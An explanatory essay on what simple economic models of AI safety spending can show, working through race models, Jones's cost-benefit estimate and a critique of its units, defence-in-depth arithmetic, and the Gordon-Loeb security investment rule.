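# What simple economic models of AI safety spending can and cannot tell practitioners

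## What a toy model of safety spending is

An economic model of AI safety spending is a small set of equations about how a *developer* (the company, team or country building an AI system) divides limited money, computing power or time between making the system more capable and making it safe. Safety work includes testing the system before release, training it to follow its developer's intentions and monitoring it in use. It competes with capability work because the same engineers and chips can do either. The *disaster* is the bad outcome in the model, usually one that ends everyone's payoffs.

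Most simple economic models of AI safety spending are toy models. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) describe toy models as highly idealised and extremely simple, and argue that their purpose is to give individual scientists understanding. A toy model isolates one mechanism, and its author usually knows that several of its assumptions are false. The earliest well-known example, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, concerns a race in which teams skimp on safety to win. The economist Charles Jones later asked how much a whole society should spend on safety, and several new race models appeared in 2026.

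### The common structure

Nearly all toy models of safety spending have the same four parts: a scarce resource, a choice about how to divide it, a function that turns safety effort into a probability of disaster, and a payoff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses all four in close to textbook form. In its model, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or beat people across a wide range of mental work. Resources that a firm spends on speed raise its chance of arriving first, while those it spends on safety lower the risk of disaster but delay its arrival.

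Modellers know least about how safety effort affects the chance of disaster, and they are free to choose the function that describes it. A straight line is the simplest option. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sketches a curve instead, in which the chance of safety after a time τ is 1 − e^(−λτ). The rate λ rises with investment in safety research, but by less with each extra dollar. If λ is 0.1 a year and the wait is ten years, the chance of safety is 63%. Doubling λ raises that chance to 86%, and doubling λ again raises it to 98%.

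### One developer, worked through

Suppose a developer puts a share x of its budget into capability and the rest into safety. If nothing goes wrong, its AI is worth x. The probability of disaster is 0.8x, so a developer that spends everything on capability runs an 80% risk, and one that spends nothing on capability runs none. A disaster leaves the developer with zero. Its expected payoff is the value of the AI times the chance of keeping it:

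x(1 − 0.8x) = x − 0.8x²

The slope of this payoff is 1 − 1.6x, which is positive when x is below 0.625 and negative when x is above it. The developer therefore chooses x = 0.625 and accepts a disaster probability of 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%. This is the best choice for a developer that knows the risk exactly, because at that point the extra value from raising x slightly is offset by the extra chance of losing everything.

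Now add bystanders, who lose 0.5 if the disaster happens. Their loss is an *externality*: a cost (it can also be a benefit) that falls on others and that the chooser does not count. If the developer did have to count it, say because a court would make it pay, its payoff would become

x(1 − 0.8x) − 0.5 × 0.8x = 0.6x − 0.8x²

The slope is now 0.6 − 1.6x, the best choice is x = 0.375, and the risk falls to 30%.

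| | Counts only its own payoff | Also counts the loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| Share spent on capability | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Probability of disaster | 50% | 30% |
| Developer's expected payoff, before any compensation | 0.3125 | 0.2625 |
| Expected loss to others | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total for everyone | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |

The technology, the budget and the developer's knowledge are the same in both columns, so the externality accounts for the whole gap of 20 percentage points. Moving to the right-hand column would save the bystanders 0.10 but cost the developer 0.05, so a developer left to itself will not do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an externality of this sort, in which firms that deploy AI agents without verifying their work keep the gains while the risk spreads to everyone else.

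Economists use the term *comparative static* for a result that describes how a model's outcome changes when one parameter changes, such as "a larger loss to others lowers x". In this example, each additional 0.1 of loss to others lowers x by 0.05 and the risk by four percentage points.

Surprisingly, making the technology more dangerous can leave the risk unchanged. If the slope rises from 0.8 to 1, the developer cuts x to 0.5 and the risk stays at 50%. Any other slope above 0.5 gives the same risk. (Below that, the developer puts its whole budget into capability.) The chosen risk depends on an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. On a straight line through zero, one percent more capability spending raises the probability of disaster by one percent, so the elasticity is 1. If the curve 0.8x² replaces the line, the elasticity is 2,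 and the developer picks x of about 0.65 and a risk of one third. In this family of curves the chosen risk is always 1/(1 + elasticity), so the 50% figure comes from the shape of the line and not from how dangerous AI is.

A number like 0.8 usually comes from *calibration*, which means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces target numbers. The targets may be data or just judgments. Suppose a panel of experts guessed that a developer with half its budget in capability runs a 40% risk. The line 0.8x would reproduce that guess, and so would the curve 1.6x², capped at 100%. The developer accepts a 50% risk on the line and 33% on the curve, and the panel's guess gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

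### Adding rivals and time

When a model includes rivals, a developer's payoff depends on who wins. A *contest function* converts the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. A common one divides each developer's effort by the total, so efforts of 3 and 1 give chances of 75% and 25%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and his co-authors in which the highest score wins outright, so a team can lose the entire prize by being slightly more cautious.

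Modellers also need a way to predict what rivals will do, and they usually use the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Imagine two developers that can race (develop at full speed) or pace (hold capability back so that safety can keep up). Each scores 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each developer scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would score higher if both paced.

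Models that run over time replace the single probability of disaster with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. The scarce resource is in effect time for the threshold to catch up.

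### Possibility, direction, size and forecast

Gibbard and Varian (1978) observe in *Economic Models*, a standard reference in the philosophy of economics, that a model builder asks what would follow if certain stated conditions held, and can answer by deduction alone. Such answers can support claims about the world that vary widely in strength.

The weakest claim is that an outcome is possible. The one-developer example proves that a well-informed developer that consistently pursues its own interest can accept a 50% chance of ruin, so such a risk doesn't require ignorance or recklessness. Checking the algebra is enough to establish this. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses Thomas Schelling's famous checkerboard model. Coins of two types sit on a grid, and a coin moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours match it. Sharply separated blocks form, which proves that mild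 preferences could produce strong segregation in a city, but not that they do.

A claim about the direction of an effect needs more. Gibbard and Varian distinguish models that approximate reality from models that caricature it by deliberately exaggerating one feature to make its effect stand out. The line 0.8x is a caricature, since nobody chose it to fit data. On their account, a conclusion from a caricature can help explain a real situation if it is robust, meaning that it still holds under a different caricature. The externality result keeps its direction when the curve 0.8x² replaces the line, though the sizes change. With the curve, counting the loss to others lowers x from 0.65 to 0.5 and the risk from 33% to 20%.

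For every curve, counting the loss to others never raises the risk the developer chooses. Let V be the developer's own payoff, p the probability of disaster and L the loss to others. Choice A is best for the developer alone, so V(A) ≥ V(B). Choice B is best once the loss counts, so V(B) − L·p(B) ≥ V(A) − L·p(A). Adding the two inequalities cancels the V terms and leaves L·p(B) ≤ L·p(A). Since L is positive, p(B) ≤ p(A).

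That settles the direction only for a developer without rivals, since one with rivals may hand the lead to someone less careful by holding back. Sugden also objects more generally to relying on robustness, because the checks involve only models. Somebody still has to make an inductive leap from the model to real cities or real firms. He compares this to inferring segregation in Cleveland from segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia, and thinks it reasonable to the extent that the model describes a *credible* world, one that could exist given what is known about how causes work.

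For AI races, some evidence supports that leap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the option labelled Unsafe. This supports the direction of the effect that race models assume, but the participants were people playing a game, and company boards and governments may behave differently.

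The predicted direction of an effect can also differ between models, and even within one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) derives higher safety investment from rules that set a minimum safety level, but cites earlier work in which well-meant rules reduce it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always speed up the expected arrival of AGI, but that whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. To use that result, a practitioner would need to know which side of the cutoff the real market is on, which can't be derived from the model.

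The size of an effect is harder still to establish. The move from 50% to 33% above came from one elasticity, so a claim about size needs measurements of whichever parameters drive the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and presents its own contribution as the decomposition of the racing incentive into parts, and the size of those parts. If the calibration is poor, little of that contribution is left.

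A forecast needs measured parameters, good reason to think that the model omits nothing important, and evidence that people behave as the equilibrium requires. The last condition fails more often than newcomers expect. *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) describes a game, played by audiences at nine universities, in which two players each name a sum between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower sum, and if the sums differ, the player who named the higher one pays the other $5. If both name $300, either could do better by naming $299, which pays $304. The same reasoning applies to every sum above $180, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $180. About 13% of respondents chose $180, and 56% chose $300.

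Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, concludes that models are fables. A good one makes a theme clear and may change how people think, but he thinks very few can support serious advice. He takes a stronger position in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (Rubinstein, 2026), which rewrites a Chekhov story. In his version, an employer with 17 pretexts for docking a governess's pay calculates that she will accept the first eight, but she refuses the first and leaves. Rubinstein argues that a model needs neither predictive power nor empirical tests. That standard is fair for the one-developer example but too lenient for a model whose author attaches percentages to a policy.

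### When a fable turns into advice

Readers often slide from the weaker claims to the stronger ones without noticing. Pfleiderer (2014) describes this problem in *Camaleones* (*Chameleons* in English). He does not object to models that only record what follows from a set of assumptions. He calls a model a chameleon when people draw policy conclusions from it but, once a critic questions its assumptions, defend it as only theory. He proposes filtering models before applying them, by asking whether their critical assumptions fit what is already known about the world.

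The slide from a model's result to a claim about the world often starts when people shorten the result to "Q shows that X", leaving out "under certain assumptions". In a passage that Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes as the essence of Pfleiderer's paper, Pfleiderer writes that "some people start taking X as a plausible statement about the real world". The literature on AI races has mild cases of this. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* introduces the theoretical model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with "new study finds", though it keeps the "may". RAND, a policy research organisation, concedes that its model of an international AGI race leaves out much of the real one, but still infers that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

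Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to the filter and argue that economists should put doubtful models through rigorous empirical tests instead of rejecting them in advance. Pfleiderer's paper had already argued that this expects too much of the available data, because clean natural experiments that could separate one model from another are rare. Pfleiderer's argument is the stronger one for AI safety spending. Researchers can test parts of these models, as the race experiment did, but nobody can estimate the full relation between safety budgets and disasters when no disasters have been recorded.

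## How much should society spend? Jones's cost-benefit model

In the one-developer example, the bystanders bore a loss but had no say over the budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) instead models a whole society that sets the budget, counts every loss to its living members and faces no rivals. He takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks what share of its income this society should give up to make extinction less likely. The idea came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

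### The condition for the best budget

One representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. Consumption gives utility u(c) now. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x). If it survives, the person enjoys the rest of life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV, with c + x = y

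where β discounts the future. Moving one more dollar into safety costs u′(c), the utility of the last dollar consumed. It gains −δ′(x)·βV, the fall in risk times the value of what survives. At the best choice the cost equals the gain:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c)·c. The left side becomes x/c, which is the same as s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. On the right, −δ′(x)·x equals the risk times its elasticity to spending (written as a positive number). So

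s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of life relative to consumption)

Jones first uses numbers meant to be low. He assumes a 1% risk over two decades and an elasticity of 0.01, which means that one percent more spending lowers the risk to 0.9999%. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person of $56,000. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

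The $10 million is a *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, write that researchers can find such sums by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

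### The risk function and its results

For the full solution Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

The first term is risk that spending cannot remove. The second is removable risk, which shrinks by a constant proportion with each extra unit of spending. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α is the effectiveness of their combined spending. Because α is hard to interpret by itself, Jones sets it through a more intuitive parameter, ξ, using αN = −T·ln(1 − ξ).

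| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of life | In years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
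| θ | Curvature of utility: how fast extra consumption loses its appeal | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year | fixed |
| W_F | Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

In the baseline case in Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best budgets are large relative to GDP and apply in every year of the period.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP | Remaining risk | Elasticity at the solution |
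|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% | 0.275 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | 0.207 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | 0.268 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9 | 0.93% | 0.058 |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2 | 0.93% | 0.074 |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5 | 0.57% | 0.237 |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56% | 0.234 |

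"Modest concern" means counting one future generation the size of today's population.

Jones also drew the uncertain parameters at random 10 million times, treating every value in each range as equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. (Jones's conclusion places "more than 8%" beside the baseline parameters, and a minister's lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), repeats it as the baseline result. It is the simulation average.)

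Zero is the right budget when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones approximates this rule as

ξT × willingness to pay < 1

where willingness to pay is what a person would give, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the risk strikes, so the value of life falls from 180 to 135, and discounting takes it to about 120. Multiplying by the 1% risk and the removable half gives 0.6 of a year's GDP. At baseline the left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above 1. If φ or ξ were a fifth as large, it would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

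### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline result fails a simple check. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This spending reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At Jones's own value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so the programme costs about four times what it is worth.

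The problem appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in *years* of consumption but treats income and spending as amounts per *ten-year period*. As a result, the calculation counts the protection that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the cost. Dividing the value of life by ten (that is, by T) makes the units match. The rule for spending nothing becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1, and the baseline value of this product drops from 3 to 0.3. The best budget is then zero in the baseline and in most of the simulation runs. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes 0.18%.

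There is still a case for spending after this correction, but it depends on different assumptions. Risk and the value of life enter the solution only as a product, so a risk ten times higher offsets a value of life ten times lower. With the corrected units, a 10% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP, and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median risk estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, although the survey asked about the long run and not the next decade. Concern for future people also matters more after the correction. At a 1% risk, counting one future generation raises the corrected budget from zero to about 5% of GDP. Someone who accepts the survey's estimates can still accept Jones's conclusion, but Jones's claim that a cautious 1% risk and pure self-interest are enough does not hold at the baseline.

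In the August 2025 slides, Jones keeps the original figures but ends with a more modest claim, that spending $100 billion a year (a third of 1% of GDP) is straightforward to justify. Over ten years this comes to about $3,000 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, but Jones's baseline curve gives a reduction of only 0.011 points. The published version is the last chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), and in its abstract Jones still defends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios.

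### What the money would buy

The parameter ξ is not based on any data. It describes what would happen if a country spent its entire GDP on AI safety for a year, about 300,000 times the roughly $100 million that DT Next reports as actual annual spending. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

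Yet whether society should spend anything depends on ξ. With the other parameters at Jones's baseline (or, with the units corrected, the risk set at 10%), the best budget is zero if ξ is 0.15 and 7.2% of GDP if it is 0.2. The best budget rises to 15.8% at 0.5, then falls to 12.5% at 0.8, because less money is needed when spending is more effective. Nobody has measured ξ, and a change of 0.05 can move the model's recommendation from no spending to a programme larger than most countries' defence budgets.

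The rough calculation can't show this cliff because it multiplies three positive numbers, including an elasticity fixed at 0.01, and so always gives a positive budget. In Jones's risk function, the elasticity changes with spending, from about 0.01 when society spends 0.3% of GDP to 0.275 at the baseline solution. Putting the solution's values into the condition gives 0.275 × 0.67% × 103, or 19%, which corresponds to the 15.8% budget. (The 103 is the value of life after adjusting for ageing, discounting and lower consumption.) Jones calls the rough calculation informative, but it gives little independent support for the 15.8% budget because the solution's elasticity is 27 times as large.

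Random sampling doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Spending at least 1% is best in 65.1% of the sampled parameter combinations, but that share depends on the ranges Jones chose to sample from. When he widened the range for the risk from 0–2% to 0–10%, the average optimal budget rose from 8.1% to 20.7%, and the share of combinations in which spending nothing is best fell from 33.1% to 12.8%.

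When the risk is uncertain, society should base its budget on the expected risk, so averaging the best budgets for each possible risk is also a mistake. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. On Jones's figures, the best budget is zero in the first case and 23.2% in the second. Society has to pick one budget before it knows which case it is in, and only the expected risk of 1% matters to the person in the model. The best single budget is therefore 15.8%, rather than the 11.6% that averaging gives.

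### Is extinction the sum of single deaths?

The value of life is well measured, but for a different kind of risk. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment printed with the chapter, Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that the usual estimates involve risks far short of extinction and precautions that mostly protect whoever pays for them. To apply these estimates to extinction, Jones has to assume that everyone dying is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. He also leaves open who would do the spending.

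Chevalier looks instead at what the United States pays to avoid asteroid strikes. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of spending has cut by 1.2 in 100,000 the chance, over ten years, of a strike that would wipe out the US population. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at around $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure for the value of a life is $7.5 million. If that value is cut to a tenth, even his original calibration gives a budget of zero.

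That doesn't show that $0.75 million is the right value. Chevalier suggests that voters may misjudge very small probabilities, and that countries can free-ride because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems look worse for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion and a country that holds back gives others a reason to press ahead. Her evidence is better read as a warning about what governments will do than as a reason to revise how much they should spend.

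Passing the test also doesn't mean that AI safety is the best use of the next dollar. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) points out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000.

### Can society buy safety without slowing AI?

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) calls it "admirably bold" but questions nearly every part of the set-up. The nature of the investment is much less clear for AI than it was during the pandemic, when people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. Lashkari suggests climate change, whose risks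 are better understood, as a closer parallel and puts US spending on it at about 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

He also doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI are separate choices. Most of the safety measures that leading researchers have proposed would affect AI development. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) presents a model in which extra computing power for safety has to come from either customers or capability research, and taking it from research delays every later advance. If Gans is right, the cost of safety is mostly lost growth, which Jones's x leaves out. Even on a milder view, spending 15.8% of GDP on safety would inevitably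 affect AI development, since AI investment itself was only about 1% of US GDP when Lashkari spoke.

Another of Lashkari's objections concerns ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A cautious society might choose the budget that does best under the worst probability it considers plausible. If only the size of the risk is in doubt, it plans for the highest plausible risk and spends more. But if it also can't rule out that safety spending is useless, that becomes the worst case, and it spends nothing. Lashkari would also let society learn about the danger as it adopts AI, whereas the person in Jones's model sets the budget once, at the start.

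The model also leaves out private incentives. Jones's representative person bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, so the model contains no externality and can't show how far companies' own choices fall short of what would be best for society. Jones acknowledges this at the end of the paper and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Other critics dispute the risk itself. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust surveys of experts, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is framed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people but doesn't ask what it would gain. Gans makes the related argument that people are unlikely to threaten a system they find so valuable, so it would have less reason to attack them. In the model, either argument lowers δ0. But δ0 would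 have to fall a long way before safety spending stopped being worthwhile, because even a small risk can justify cheap and effective precautions.

### Accepting risk for growth

If safety means slower AI, an earlier model of Jones's is closer to the real choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones holds safety fixed and asks how much risk to accept for growth. Each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% hazard rate of extinction. Society should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the hazard rate. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 times annual consumption, and that ratio rises as people get richer.

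How soon the value of life reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the value used in the 2025 model, consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the hazard rate is 2% a year, the target is 5, and society should stop at once because life is already worth more than that.

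In a second version of the model, AI is a single gamble. With a curvature of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. If AI would also halve ordinary mortality, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. The forecast for medicine affects the limit more than the forecast for growth, since even infinite consumption without medical gains would raise it only to 7.1%.

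In the 2025 model, society chooses how much safety to have, with the technology fixed. The earlier model instead fixes safety and lets society choose how much to use the technology. Neither lets society wait until research has made AI safer, an omission Jones points out in the earlier paper. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the earlier model by adding the option to pause. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, the extended model showed pausing to be best for some parameter values. In *The economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner combine growth and extinction risk in a related model. They find that very large safety budgets are justified and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

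### Starting from a list of projects

Shulman and Thornley do not use a risk curve. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and estimate that funding them all for a decade would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They judge that this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

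At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of dying from it falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points.

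That makes the argument easier to check than Jones's, since a critic can dispute each project and its price. The reduction of 0.1 points is still a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their estimate is also far more optimistic than Jones's. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of one year's US GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve the same money would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, which is less than a twentieth as much. Part of the gap arises because most of the money would go to pandemic defences such as prototype vaccines and pathogen monitoring, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Their result supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general but gives little guidance on how large an AI safety budget should be.

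## How should a safety budget be divided among layers of defence?

Jones's model treats safety as a single good that society can buy in any amount. A developer with a fixed safety budget also has to decide what to buy, and developers usually spread the money over several imperfect layers of safeguards. For example, a company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, then add one filter for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. With this approach, called *defence in depth*, harm occurs only if every layer fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management, but adds that attackers who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate.

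### When failures multiply

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous events. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer doesn't change the others' chances of missing, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of events. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this arithmetic to ten layers. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. But if they always fail in the same circumstances, the joint failure rate is still 10%, and the money spent on nine of the layers buys no extra protection.

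Real layers fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose a common cause, such as a flaw in a component that all three layers rely on, defeats every layer 2% of the time. The rest of the time, each layer independently misses 10% of cases. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the 0.1% rate for fully independent layers. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would lower the rate from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the frequency of the common cause would lower it to 1.10%.

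Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, describes a milder kind of dependence, in which each layer after the first misses f times its usual share of what the earlier layers let through. If f is 3, the second and third layers each miss 30% of what reaches them, and the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%. More layers keep helping as long as f times the miss rate stays below 1, whereas the common cause keeps the joint miss rate at 2% or above however many layers there are. The layers' individual miss rates are the same in both versions, so a developer can't tell from them which version applies.

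The difference grows with the number of attackers. If a thousand independent attackers each face three independent layers, and have a 10% chance of getting through each layer, the chance that at least one attacker gets through all three is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A fourth layer cuts this to about 10%. Lohn finds it reassuring that the number of layers needed rises much more slowly than the number of attackers. In this example, one more layer offsets roughly ten times as many attackers. But if each attacker also has a separate 2% chance of exploiting a common cause, one of the thousand is almost certain to succeed, however many layers the defender adds.

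### The assumed returns decide the split

Even with independent layers, the best way to divide a budget depends on how each layer's miss rate falls as spending on it rises. Suppose the miss rate is exp(−kb), where b is spending and k is the layer's effectiveness. Multiplying the miss rates of two layers adds their exponents:

exp(−k₁b₁) × exp(−k₂b₂) = exp(−(k₁b₁ + k₂b₂))

Only the sum in brackets matters, so every dollar should go to the layer with the larger k. If k is the same for both, the developer can divide the money in any proportion. Other curves give different advice, as a budget of 4 shows:

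| Miss rate of one layer | Joint miss rate, all 4 on one layer | Joint miss rate, 2 on each of two layers | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−b) | 1.8% | 1.8% | Any split |
| 1/(1 + b) | 20% | 11% | Spread the money |
| exp(−b²/4) | 1.8% | 13.5% | Concentrate the money |

As a general rule, the next dollar should go to the layer whose miss rate it would cut by the largest *percentage*. On the first curve, that percentage stays the same however much has been spent. On the second, it shrinks as spending grows, so the next dollar always does more in a neglected layer, and splitting the budget over four layers would bring the joint miss rate down to 6%. On the third, it grows with spending, as it might for a research method that achieves little until it reaches a certain scale.

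As in the calibration example, one measurement can't show which curve applies. If a layer misses a third of dangerous events after spending of b = 2, its miss rate could follow 1/(1 + b), in which case there is reason to start a second layer, or exp(−0.55b), in which case there is none.

The advice changes again when the layers' failures are dependent. Lohn assumes that a layer's price is inversely related to its miss rate. If we ignore the small risk that no amount of money removes, a budget that buys one layer with a 10% miss rate could instead buy two layers at 20% each, three at 30% each, and so on.

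| Layers bought | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.7% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 50% |

If the layers fail independently, the developer's best choice is to buy four cheap ones. With a dependence factor of 2, its best choice is to buy two better ones, and buying four cheap layers would leave it worse off than buying one.

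### Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule

How large should the total be? The standard model in computer security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has data worth protecting. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing extra, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

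(v − S(z, v))·L − z

Spending should stop when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb find this point for two families of curves that give the probability of a loss after spending z: v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1). Here v is the probability with no spending, and α and β (with β at least 1) measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best budget is always below 1/e, about 37%, of the loss expected with no spending.

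The firm should often spend a much smaller share of the expected loss. Take the first family with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. If an attack is certain to succeed without protection (v = 1), the firm should spend $100,000, which is 25% of the expected loss and the largest share this curve justifies. If v is 0.5, it should spend about $41,000, or 21%. With the second family and the same α and L, the firm should spend nothing when v is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7. Above the upper limit, the data is so exposed that it costs too much to protect. A firm with several sets of data may therefore do best to protect those that are moderately vulnerable.

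The 37% comes from the same percentage rule that decides the split between layers. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z. The last dollar saves one dollar, a proportional cut of 1/R. If every earlier dollar achieved at least as large a proportional cut, the loss before any spending must have been at least R·exp(z/R). So the budget, as a share of that original loss, is at most

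(z/R)·exp(−z/R)

This expression is never larger than 1/e, a value it reaches when z equals R.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves the rule for every curve of this kind (called *log-convex*). Baryshnikov proved it independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Lelarge also explains how such curves could arise. If a firm chooses among independent protections whose miss rates multiply, and can buy them in fractions, it buys the best value first, so each further dollar cuts the combined miss rate by a smaller percentage.

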